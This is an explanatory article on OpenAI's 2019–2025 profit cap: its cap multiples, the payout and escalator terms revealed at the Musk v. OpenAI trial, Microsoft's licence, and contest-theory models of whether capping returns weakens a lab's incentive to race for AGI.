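# OpenAI's profit cap and the incentive to race for AGI

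## What was OpenAI's profit cap, and why was it created?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had a profit cap from March 2019 to October 2025. The cap was the maximum payout that each investor, and each employee who held a stake in the business, agreed to accept. Everything the business earned beyond those maximums belonged to the nonprofit that controlled it. The cap mattered because OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company that owned such systems might earn more than any company in history, and the cap settled in advance who would own those earnings. The cap interests people who study competition between AI developers because it may also have changed how badly the people at OpenAI wanted to reach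 AGI before anyone else.

### A nonprofit that needed billions

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. OpenAI (2015) argued in its founding announcement that researchers with no duty to produce a financial return could focus on benefiting humanity. Donors including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

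The work turned out to be expensive. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported an estimate that computing for a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2 had cost millions of dollars. Salaries were also high, with research director Ilya Sutskever earning more than $1.9 million in 2016. OpenAI had to pay market rates for servers, unlike Google and other corporate rivals, which owned cloud businesses. Musk, the largest early donor, reduced his commitment in early 2018 and left the board.

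By March 2019 OpenAI was planning to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. Sutskever wrote in a Reddit comment, which TechCrunch quoted on the day of the restructuring, that without a massive increase in spending on computing, OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge of research, let alone build AGI. Few donors give billions of dollars with nothing in return, but investors might provide that much if they could expect a return.

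It was unclear how OpenAI would produce that return. In a report for the AI Now Institute, Brian Merchant recounts a public interview in spring 2019 in which Altman said that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no plans to. Altman said he had made investors a "soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, he said he was serious.

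### The rule of March 2019

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a new company which it called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a type of firm in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners share in the profits. The original nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled it as general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

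OpenAI negotiated the cap with each limited partner in advance. For the first round of investors, which included Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation, it set the cap at 100 times the sum invested, a ratio called the cap multiple. OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds because later investors would take less risk. Returns above the caps, called the residual, belonged to the nonprofit.

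In the simplest case, an investor who put $10 million into the first round could lose all of it if OpenAI did badly. If OpenAI did well, the investor would keep all returns up to $1 billion and nothing beyond that, however much more OpenAI earned.

The 100x cap applied only to first-round investors. TechCrunch's report on the restructuring led with that figure and mentioned only further down that later rounds would get a smaller multiple. A later forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, corrected the belief that 100x applied to the whole company, which its writer admits to having shared. It suggested thinking of OpenAI as a company that tends to negotiate caps with investors. This matters for arguments about incentives because two people with stakes in OpenAI could reach their limits at very different levels of success. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not in the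 first round, and OpenAI would not tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was.

A speaker in STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a transcript from Stanford's entrepreneurship program, compared the capped stake to a bond. The stake ended once OpenAI had paid it out, so the company owed its investors a finite amount, while an ordinary company's obligation has no end. The comparison fits the upper limit but little else. A bondholder is owed a stated sum on a stated date and can pursue a borrower who does not pay. OpenAI's first investors had only Altman's soft promise, so their stake was closer to an ordinary share with a cap on its returns.

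### What the founders said the cap was for

The March 2019 announcement, which Brockman and Sutskever signed, gives two reasons for the structure. The prospect of a return would let OpenAI raise capital and offer employees something like the equity they could get at a startup. Capping that return would leave most of the value with everyone else, because OpenAI expected success to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

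To illustrate the second reason, suppose all the caps together came to $100 billion. If AGI earned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would receive 99 percent of it. If AGI earned $200 billion, the nonprofit would receive half. If OpenAI became a merely successful software company and earned $80 billion, nothing would be left for the nonprofit. The promise to humanity therefore depended on OpenAI succeeding on a scale no company ever had. OpenAI told Kahn that if the company ever created AGI, it was certain to be worth many times the cap.

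Neither reason has to do with racing. The announcement mentions the danger of a competitive race, but the remedy it proposes is a merger with another developer. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published after releasing ChatGPT, does claim that the cap itself would make OpenAI more careful. It says OpenAI capped shareholders' returns so that it would have no incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The essay lists sharing the benefits, the main reason in 2019, second and in brackets.

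In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020), an outside observer, interpreted the structure as a compromise forced by OpenAI's own beliefs. Irpan reasoned that if AGI might be near, OpenAI had to raise money for hardware and talent or lose its influence over how the field developed. Irpan saw the cap and the nonprofit board as attempts to keep investors' money from pulling the organization away from its mission.

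### Was 100x a limit at all?

Many people in 2019 thought the cap was too high to be a meaningful limit. TechCrunch reported the view that the structure was "limited" in name only and suggested that a cap of 10x or 20x would have met many of the same goals. Vice sarcastically called the caps "extremely modest" and said OpenAI now existed partly to enrich venture capitalists. According to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of Karen Hao's 2020 reporting for MIT Technology Review, some critics went further and called the 100-fold limit a ploy to raise expectations. Announcing a cap of 100 times an investor's money also implies that such a return is possible.

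The complaint is partly right. To turn $10 million into $1 billion in ten years, an investment has to grow by about 58 percent every year, and very few do. So in most futures where OpenAI did well, the cap would not affect a first-round investor's return.

Risk is a reasonable defence of the 100x cap, though. Suppose an investor expects either the full capped payout or nothing. Ignoring the years of waiting, they need at least a 10 percent chance of the full payout to break even on average with a 10x cap, but only a 1 percent chance with a 100x cap. In 2019, OpenAI had about 100 employees, no revenue and no plan for any, and many researchers thought the technology it wanted to build was a long way off. It might have raised very little money with a 10x cap.

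OpenAI and its critics disagreed mainly about whether AGI was a realistic possibility. TechCrunch compared the offer to good terms on Martian real estate. Anyone who shared that view had to regard the cap as meaningless, since only AGI would trigger it, while someone who expected AGI to be worth trillions could regard the same cap as giving away nearly everything. Both could agree that the cap did nothing about the profit motive before it was reached.

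### The promises that came with it

OpenAI surrounded the cap with other commitments, and some of them bore more directly on safety than the cap did.

Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the partnership's legal duty to the aims of the Charter came before their returns, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. This condition appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Capped investors therefore accepted both a limit on their returns and the chance that the nonprofit would decide, for safety reasons, to pay them nothing.

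Only a minority of the nonprofit's board members could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time, and only members without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. In March 2019 the board consisted of three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders, including Hoffman, whose foundation had invested.

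OpenAI had already promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI restated the promise, saying it was willing to merge with such an organization even if its investors then got reduced payouts or none.

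The pledge directly addresses the incentive to race, since a developer that keeps it stops competing when winning is worth most. But the Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" and names no one outside OpenAI who could judge whether a rival qualifies or enforce the pledge.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's pledge to step aside for another project still stands. In April 2026, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, a new statement of how OpenAI means to operate. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no mention of the pledge in it and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the new principles foresee working with other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, and OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, including the pledge,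 on June 24, 2026.

Still, OpenAI's stated outlook has moved away from the pledge. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) covers a post of November 30, 2026, in which Altman and Brockman called for common safety standards and backed a competitive ecosystem over a race with a single winner. A promise to drop out and help the leader makes sense if the first project to reach AGI will decide the outcome, but it fits awkwardly with a hope that many developers will keep competing. The pledge formally remains in place, but it would be rash to count on it.

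OpenAI never made the cap permanent. In its 2019 announcement, it said it hoped the structure would last until the mission was complete, but it reserved the right to change the implementation "as the world changes". It said its legal and personal commitment was to the mission. In October 2025, it replaced the capped stakes with conventional equity, as set out in OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### What a cap could limit

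Three terms from contest theory, the branch of economics that studies how hard people compete for rewards, help in assessing whether the cap weakened the incentive to race. The prize is what a contestant gains by winning. The prize gap is the difference between what the contestant receives for coming first and for coming second. The marginal incentive is the extra expected gain from a little more effort or speed. Someone deciding whether to skip a month of safety testing is weighing a marginal incentive, which depends on the prize gap. If first and second place receive the same amount, contestants have no reason to hurry, even when the prize is huge.

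In the table's invented example, an investor has put $10 million into OpenAI, with returns capped at $1 billion. Without the cap, the stake would pay $5 billion if OpenAI reached AGI first and $800 million if it came second. Moving faster would raise the chance of coming first by five percentage points.

| | Without a cap | With a $1 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| Payout for coming first | $5 billion | $1 billion |
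| Payout for coming second | $800 million | $800 million |
| Prize gap | $4.2 billion | $200 million |
| Expected gain from moving faster | $210 million | $10 million |

"Flattening the payoff" means that the investor's payout rises with OpenAI's success until it reaches $1 billion, then stays the same. The cap's effect depends on the invented figures. If second place were worth $1.5 billion without the cap, the capped investor would get $1 billion whether OpenAI came first or second, and would have no financial reason to care who won. If first place were worth only $900 million, the cap would change nothing.

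Discussions of the cap often fail to distinguish between its possible limits on investors' wealth, the organization's gain and the incentive to race. The contracts directly limited investors' wealth, and also limited employees' wealth.

The caps put no limit on what OpenAI as a whole could gain. Once OpenAI had paid every holder in full, every further dollar would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI later claimed that the cap removed its incentive to capture value without bound. That is true of its shareholders, but much less obviously true of the nonprofit, which could spend the money on its mission.

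The cap's effect on racing depends on who sets the pace and what they want. According to the speaker in the STVP transcript, Altman held no equity in OpenAI while the other founders held capped stakes, so the cap could not have influenced the chief executive as it might have influenced them. People at OpenAI also had a reason to be first besides money. The Charter states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any effect on how AGI turns out, and anyone who believes that has a reason to hurry regardless of pay. The cap was also a contract between OpenAI and its own investors, so it could not reduce what Google stood to gain from building AGI first.

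## Who would have received what under the cap?

For most of the time the cap existed, the only multiple the public knew was the 100x that OpenAI announced for its first round in 2019. Many of the other terms became public in spring 2026, when a federal court in Oakland, California, heard Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business for private gain with Microsoft's help, which all the defendants denied. The jury saw board papers and investor lists and heard experts explain the contracts. One can use this evidence to estimate what each group would have received at different levels of success.

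The contracts stated each holder's profit cap in dollars, as a "target redemption amount". Once OpenAI had paid a holder that amount, the claim ended. A court exhibit gave the University of Michigan's target redemption amount as $2 billion, which was the most the university could receive while the cap was in force. The word "target" misled several news outlets. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*, which drew on the exhibit, reported that the university's stake was now worth $2 billion. The EduLedger's *Universities Are Betting Big on AI and Some Are Already Cashing In* used the right term but took it to mean that Michigan expected to get that much back.

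### Cap multiples from 100x to 6x

Michigan had invested $20 million, so its $2 billion ceiling was exactly the 100x OpenAI had announced. The Next Web lists four other investors from the same period. Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation invested $50 million each, a Y Combinator fund invested $10 million, and the trust of Paul Buchheit, a Google veteran, invested $3 million. The Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer* gives the same sums for Michigan, Khosla and Aphorism. The five investments total $133 million. Microsoft later invested almost a hundred times as much, on much less generous terms.

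Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an independent dossier on the case, breaks Microsoft's cap down by investment.

| Holder and date | Contribution | Target redemption amount | Cap multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, first round | $20 million | $2 billion | 100x |
| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20x |
| Microsoft, March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6x |
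| Microsoft, January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6x |
| Microsoft, all three | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7x |

The 20x figure for 2019 is probably right. It comes from a dossier, which is weaker evidence than a contract, but the dossier's three amounts add up to $92 billion, the same total as in Microsoft's board papers. If the 2019 amount were wrong, another amount would have to be wrong too, to offset it.

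The table also helps interpret Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was "single digits now". He could have meant the cap for new investors or the return that early investors could still earn. Microsoft's 6x in March 2021 fits the first reading, and Michigan's target remained at 100 times its investment.

OpenAI predicted in 2019 that multiples would fall as the risk fell, and between 2019 and 2021 they did. But Microsoft got 6x again in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, when OpenAI was a far safer investment than it had been in 2021. The 2023 deal also included a clause that would raise the cap every year.

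### What the 2023 terms added up to

The best-documented figure is Microsoft's $92 billion. It comes from a memo that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent to the company's board in January 2023. Musk's lawyers showed the memo to the jury. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) and The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* both report the figure, and the latter calls it a "projection". When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that Molo should also write down zero or a negative number, since Microsoft could have lost its money.

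Two other figures are less well supported. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports testimony by David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side called as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said that OpenAI would have had to earn $275 billion to pay every holder's target redemption amount in full. Of that, $6.08 billion belonged to the nonprofit, which had contributed intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. The $275 billion total has some independent support, because Ithildin cites a pretrial ruling in which the judge put the combined caps at "north of $250 billion".

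The nonprofit therefore held both a capped stake, on the same 100x terms as the first-round investors, and the residual, which had no limit.

Schizer considered the nonprofit's capped stake suspiciously small, at about 2.2 percent of the $275 billion. Microsoft's was about a third, and he asked whether its contribution had really been 15 times as important. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because Microsoft's $13 billion was more than 200 times the value assigned to the nonprofit's contribution, so the nonprofit had much better terms per dollar contributed. Schizer's percentage also leaves out the residual, although he discussed it elsewhere in his testimony.

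His doubts make more sense when applied to the $60.8 million valuation of the nonprofit's research, which was set before anyone knew what the research would lead to. The 100x multiple magnified any error in that valuation. If the research had been worth $600 million, the same terms would have given the nonprofit a capped claim of $60 billion.

OpenAI called an expert, the Harvard law professor John Coates, to answer Schizer. According to Local News Matters, Coates said that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had offered some opinions without any quantitative analysis. He also disputed the conclusion that the nonprofit had got an unfair deal. In that account he gave no dollar figures of his own, so $275 billion and $6.08 billion are reasonable working numbers, though the contract would be a better source.

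### The order of payment

A target redemption amount gave nobody a right to be paid by a certain date. The money would have moved in roughly this order:

1. OpenAI decided whether to pay out anything at all. Under the operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a company through which employees held their stakes, the business could put any or all of its cash flow back into research and had no obligation to make a profit.
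2. If OpenAI did pay out, the earliest investors reportedly came before Microsoft.
3. Microsoft, the employees, the other investors and the nonprofit, as a capped holder, received money until each had reached its target redemption amount.
4. After that, every further dollar went to the nonprofit as the residual.

The evidence for step 2 is a single sentence in 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026), which places Michigan ahead of Microsoft in the payout structure and treats this as a sign of how early the university invested. That sentence may describe a true ranking or just the order of names in a list. The difference was small for Microsoft, because at 100x the five known early investors could claim $13.3 billion between them, less than 5 percent of the total.

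The order of payment matters more for the early investors' incentives. If OpenAI paid them first, they could reach their caps long before Microsoft reached its own, and further growth would then earn them nothing. If everyone shared each payment in proportion, all holders would reach their caps together, at $275 billion.

OpenAI never got close to finding out. The Next Web reported in 2026 that the company was losing $14 billion a year.

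### Who would have received the next dollar

The table below is an illustration based on the 2023 figures. It assumes that holders shared each payment in proportion to their target redemption amounts, and excludes the yearly increases. "Others" means employees and all investors except Microsoft.

| Total paid out so far | Who receives the next dollar | Microsoft has received | The nonprofit has received | Others have received |
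|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Microsoft 33 cents, the nonprofit 2 cents, others 64 cents | $33.5 billion | $2.2 billion | $64.3 billion |
| $275 billion | The nonprofit, all of it | $92 billion | $6.1 billion | $176.9 billion |
| $1 trillion | The nonprofit, all of it | $92 billion | $731.1 billion | $176.9 billion |

If OpenAI had paid out $100 billion, the exact split would have depended on the order of payment, but the nonprofit could not have received more than its $6.08 billion, because there would not yet have been a residual. A company that had paid its owners $100 billion would be an enormous commercial success, but at least about 94 percent of that money would have gone to Microsoft, other investors and staff.

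Above $275 billion, the nonprofit's share of total payouts grows with each dollar and passes one half at about $538 billion. OpenAI's 2019 promise that most of the value would go to everyone else was therefore true only if payouts exceeded that amount.

### The escalator

The January 2023 memo also described a clause, the escalator, that raised Microsoft's target by 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Luciano-Adams mentions inflation adjustments in addition to the 20 percent. Press reports in 2023 had described the 20 percent increases, but OpenAI had not acknowledged them.

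The increases compound. Ignoring inflation, Microsoft's $92 billion becomes $110 billion after one increase, $132 billion after two, $159 billion after three and $191 billion after four. In court, Molo pointed out that the amount would more than double in less than four years. If the first increase came in January 2025, the fourth would have come in January 2028.

Sources differ on how much of the total the escalator covered. The news reports apply it to the whole $92 billion, while Ithildin applies it only to the $60 billion target from the 2023 investment. On that narrower reading, Microsoft's target after four increases would be about $156 billion. Schizer spoke of increases for investors in general, which suggests a broader clause. OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025, so at most one yearly increase took effect.

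The escalator meant that OpenAI had to grow quickly just to stay equally close to paying any residual. Suppose OpenAI could pay its holders $100 billion in total today, their claims come to $275 billion, and it pays nothing until it can pay everyone in full. If the sum it could pay grows by 10 percent a year and the claims all grow by 20 percent, then after a year it could pay $110 billion against claims of $330 billion. The share of the claims it could cover would fall from 36 percent to 33 percent. In general, that share is multiplied each year by (1 + g) / 1.2, where g is the annual growth rate of the sum OpenAI could pay. If g is below 20 percent, the share falls every year and OpenAI moves further from being able to pay any residual.

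The next table continues the illustration, with the escalator applied to every claim from the first year.

| Yearly growth in what OpenAI could pay | Years to reach the residual with fixed caps | Years with the escalator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10.6 | Never |
| 20 percent | 5.5 | Never |
| 30 percent | 3.9 | 12.6 |
| 50 percent | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The escalator would have delayed reaching the cap by about two years for a company growing at 50 percent a year, and by almost nine years for one growing at 30 percent. Few large companies grow at 30 percent for more than a decade. The clause would have done little harm to the nonprofit if AGI had arrived suddenly and profits had grown very quickly, but much more if OpenAI had become very rich at an ordinary speed.

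The escalator also reduced what the nonprofit would eventually get. If total payouts were $1 trillion, fixed caps would leave the nonprofit $725 billion. Four increases on all claims would reduce that to about $430 billion. After eight increases, in January 2032, the claims would total about $1.18 trillion and the nonprofit would get nothing. If the escalator covered only Microsoft's $60 billion, the nonprofit would still get about $661 billion after four increases, so its loss depended heavily on how many holders had the clause.

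Raising a cap over time can be justified, because a fixed sum is worth less the longer an investor waits for it, and OpenAI could postpone payment for as long as it liked. Adjusting the cap for inflation would solve part of that problem, and some further increase could compensate investors for waiting. But 20 percent a year is a high return in itself. It made the capped stake resemble a loan that accumulates unpaid interest, except that the borrower had no duty to repay. It also gave the nonprofit a financial reason to want any large profits to come sooner, because each year of delay moved part of them from the nonprofit to the investors.

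### What employees held

Employees received profit participation units instead of ordinary shares. These units entitled them to a share of future profits. Much less is known about employees' caps than about Microsoft's. Employees invest no money, so their cap has to be a multiple of something else, such as the value of the units when OpenAI granted them.

The trial figures allow a rough estimate of the employees' combined claim. Subtracting Microsoft's $92 billion and the nonprofit's $6 billion from $275 billion leaves about $177 billion. The five known early investors account for $13 billion of that, leaving roughly $164 billion for employees and any other investors. GeekWire reported that Michael Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98 percent of the capital in the for-profit company. If that was true when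 the 2023 terms were set, the other cash investors had put in less than $300 million between them and could claim less than $30 billion even at 100x. Employees would then have held claims of around $150 billion, considerably more than Microsoft. This is an inference from figures that may not all be from the same date, but it suggests that employees had at least as large a financial stake in the cap as Microsoft did.

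The units came with restrictions that could matter more to an employee than the cap. Under the April 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC, an employee normally earned a quarter of the units on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly portions over the next three years. Employees could not transfer units without the company's consent. They could sell fully earned units in tender offers, which are organized sales to approved buyers, but OpenAI's management company decided who could take part, how many units they could sell, and at what price.

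Employees who left OpenAI could lose their units long before their gains reached the cap. They had 60 days to sign a general release giving up legal claims against the company, or the value of their units fell to zero. Even if they signed, OpenAI could redeem the units at any time for their fair market value in cash. The former employee would then miss out on any later gains, even if the units were still worth far less than the cap.

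These stakes could still make people rich. Local News Matters reported that Joshua Achiam, who joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and became its chief futurist, admitted under cross-examination that his equity was worth more than $10 million.

### AGI and Microsoft's licence

The profit cap limited what Microsoft could receive on its stake, but Microsoft also made money from OpenAI in other ways. It sold products that used OpenAI's technology under licence, such as its Copilot assistant, and rented servers to OpenAI. Wetter testified that the partnership had brought Microsoft about $9.5 billion of direct revenue by March 2025. GeekWire also cites an estimate by The Information of more than $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, counting server rentals, Copilot sales and payments from OpenAI's revenue. These sums don't subtract Microsoft's costs. Wetter put its total spending related to OpenAI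 at more than $100 billion.

Microsoft's own sales didn't count towards the $92 billion cap on payouts from its stake, so if it had been free to sell AGI to its customers, it could have earned any amount without exceeding the cap. The original licence prevented this by excluding AGI, though it let Microsoft use the technology OpenAI developed on the way there.

The strength of this limit depended on who decided that AGI had arrived. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reports that before October 2025 OpenAI alone made that decision. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early, based on one very capable model, to escape the partnership. The companies also reportedly had a financial definition of AGI, tied to about $100 billion of profits. That threshold is well below the $275 billion needed to satisfy all the capped holders. If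 it governed the licence, Microsoft could have lost access to new technology while most of the claims on OpenAI's profits were still unpaid.

Accounts conflict on what happened to the exclusion in 2023. According to Luciano-Adams, Molo told the court that the 2023 agreement expanded Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology to include AGI. The agreement also gave Microsoft exclusive rights to commercialize the technology and let it place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI, about one in ten of the engineers there. But Nolan describes OpenAI's power to declare AGI as a source of tension until the October 2025 deal. A declaration would have threatened Microsoft much less if Microsoft already had full rights to AGI.

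Some form of the exclusion probably survived 2023. Molo was arguing that Microsoft had taken over OpenAI's technology, so he had reason to describe Microsoft's rights broadly. According to GeekWire, when the companies renegotiated in April 2026, they deleted a clause under which a declaration of AGI could have ended Microsoft's access to later models. They would not have needed to delete it if the 2023 agreement had already removed it. Both accounts could be partly true if Microsoft gained some rights to AGI in 2023 while OpenAI kept the power to end other rights.

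The October 2025 deal greatly weakened the limit. In the recapitalization, holders exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent and the nonprofit one of 26 percent. Nolan reports that Microsoft also secured access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reached AGI, and that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify a claim of AGI. Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The deal excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware and the weights (learned parameters) of models classed as research, but Microsoft could now profit from OpenAI's AGI both as a shareholder without a cap and as a seller of the technology.

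In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause and made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, so that OpenAI could offer its technology through Microsoft's competitors. They also agreed on a new cap on the revenue OpenAI shares with Microsoft. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks*, the payments will continue until 2030, up to a reported total of $38 billion. The cap protects OpenAI's other shareholders by limiting what Microsoft is paid, but it doesn't limit the value of Microsoft's shares or set aside anything above the $38 billion for the nonprofit.

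## What should a cap on winnings do to a race, in theory?

Economists have a standard model of how hard people will compete for a reward. Its simplest version is the Tullock contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Each contestant spends effort that it cannot get back, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A lab that puts in 60 percent of the effort has a 60 percent chance of winning the prize. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) calls the basic form the Tullock lottery. For an AI developer, effort means money, computing power and staff time.

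Suppose lab A values winning at V1 and spends x1, while lab B values winning at V2 and spends x2. Lab A's expected profit is V1 × x1/(x1+x2) − x1. Lab A does best when one more dollar of effort adds exactly one dollar of expected winnings, which happens when V1 × x2/(x1+x2)² = 1. Lab B's condition is V2 × x1/(x1+x2)² = 1. Dividing one condition by the other gives x1/x2 = V1/V2, so the labs spend in proportion to what they stand to win. Putting that back into the conditions gives each lab's effort:

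- Lab A: V1²V2/(V1+V2)²
- Lab B: V1V2²/(V1+V2)²

These efforts are an equilibrium, meaning neither lab could gain by changing only its own effort. The table applies the formulas to four invented cases.

| A's value of winning | B's value of winning | A's effort | B's effort | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 50 | 100 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33% |
| 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50% |
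| 200 | 100 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 67% |

Cutting the value of winning for lab A from 100 to 50 slows lab A by 56 percent and its rival by only 11 percent. Lab A's chance of winning falls from a half to a third. If both labs accept the cut, each slows by half and their chances stay equal. A lab that caps itself alone therefore slows the race somewhat, but the main effect is to make its rival more likely to win.

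A cap on one lab can even make its rival work harder. When lab A values winning at 200, lab B is outmatched and its effort is only 22.2. If a cap lowers A's value to 100, B's effort rises to 25. In this model a contestant works hardest against an equal, so capping the lab with the most to gain makes the race closer.

The size of these effects depends on how quickly costs rise with effort. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) uses costs that rise faster than effort, which may suit a lab that has already hired the people who were easiest to find. If costs rise with the square of effort, halving the value of winning to lab A slows it by about 30 percent and lab B by less than 2 percent, and A's chance of winning falls to 41 percent. These effects are in the same direction as before, but the capped lab loses less.

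### A cap that almost never binds

OpenAI's cap took away only the part of a holder's winnings above a ceiling, C. In the contest, the value of winning therefore changes from V to E[min(V, C)], the average of what the holder would receive over all possible outcomes, with any outcome above C counted as C.

How much a rarely reached ceiling affects this average depends on how much of the value sits in the most extreme outcomes. A Pareto distribution, which economists often use for wealth, makes this easy to calculate. Every success is worth at least m, and the chance that it is worth more than some larger amount v is (m/v)^a. Here a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means that extreme outcomes are more common.

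For a above 1, the average value of a success is a × m/(a−1). The average amount above the cap is m^a × C^(1−a)/(a−1). Dividing the latter by the former gives the share of expected value that the cap removes:

(1/a) × (m/C)^(a−1)

The table illustrates caps at 100 times and 6 times the smallest success. These match OpenAI's 100x and 6x caps only if the smallest success returns exactly what an investor put in.

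| Tail exponent | 100m cap binds | 100m cap removes | 6m cap binds | 6m cap removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.6% of the time | 57% of expected value | 14% of the time | 76% of expected value |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 7% | 7% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 3% | 8% |

With a tail exponent of 1.1, the average success is worth 11m. A cap of 100m cuts that by 57 percent, to 4.7m, even though it binds in fewer than one in a hundred successes. In the Tullock contest, this reduction lowers the capped lab's effort from 25 to about 9 and its chance of winning to 30 percent. With an exponent of 2, the same cap changes almost nothing. Adding a large chance of complete failure doesn't change the percentage of expected value that the cap removes. With an exponent of 1.1, if nine in ten attempts earn nothing, the cap binds a tenth as often but still removes 57 percent.

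Nobody can measure the exponent for AGI, because there are no past AGI projects to learn from. The 2019 dispute over the 100x cap was in effect a disagreement about this number. Someone who expects AGI to resemble a very good software business is implicitly assuming an exponent of around 2, while someone who thinks AGI could be worth thousands of times more than such a business is assuming one close to 1.

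### First place against second place

So far the loser has received nothing, but suppose the winner receives W and the loser L. If p is a lab's chance of winning and x its effort, its expected profit is p × W + (1−p) × L − x, which equals L + p × (W−L) − x. The lab receives L whatever it does, so only the prize gap, W−L, affects its effort. With a cap of C, the gap for holders is min(W, C) − min(L, C).

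With more than two contestants, the same principle applies to every step in the ranking. *The psychology of prizes* (2024) derives effort in a tournament from a weighted sum of the gaps between each rank and the one below it.

The next table applies the result to OpenAI, using the $275 billion of total capped claims from the 2023 terms. For illustration, it assumes that first place is worth $5 trillion and that holders eventually receive everything up to their caps. It counts the nonprofit's small capped claim with the other holders' claims.

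| Value of second place | Total prize gap | Part that goes to capped holders | Part that goes to the nonprofit as residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $4.5 trillion | Nothing | $4.5 trillion |
| $200 billion | $4.8 trillion | $75 billion | $4.725 trillion |
| $50 billion | $4.95 trillion | $225 billion | $4.725 trillion |

If second place is worth $500 billion, holders receive their full $275 billion whether OpenAI comes first or second, so they gain nothing from being first. Under the escalator, four yearly increases on every claim would have raised the total to about $570 billion, and holders would then have received $70 billion more if OpenAI came first.

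If second place is worth only $50 billion, the cap still removes more than 95 percent of the dollar gap between first and second place. But holders can receive at most $275 billion, and most of that, $225 billion, still depends on winning.

The cap therefore works best when second place is also very valuable, and researchers disagree about whether it would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) assumes the loser gets close to nothing because the first AGI would dominate every field. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams as sharing a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed, so a team two-thirds as fast as its only rival would still get 40 percent.

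In the table's last column, almost all of the gap goes to the nonprofit. The cap therefore slows OpenAI down only if the people who set its pace care less about the nonprofit's income than about the holders' income.

A cap can also shift the competition from first place to a lower place in the ranking. Suppose five labs have capped investors, and the top three would each earn enough to pay their investors in full while the other two would earn nothing. Investors would then care a great deal about finishing in the top three, but no longer about finishing first. *The psychology of prizes* finds that when more than half the contestants share an equal top prize, people who dislike losses more than they like gains work harder than others would.

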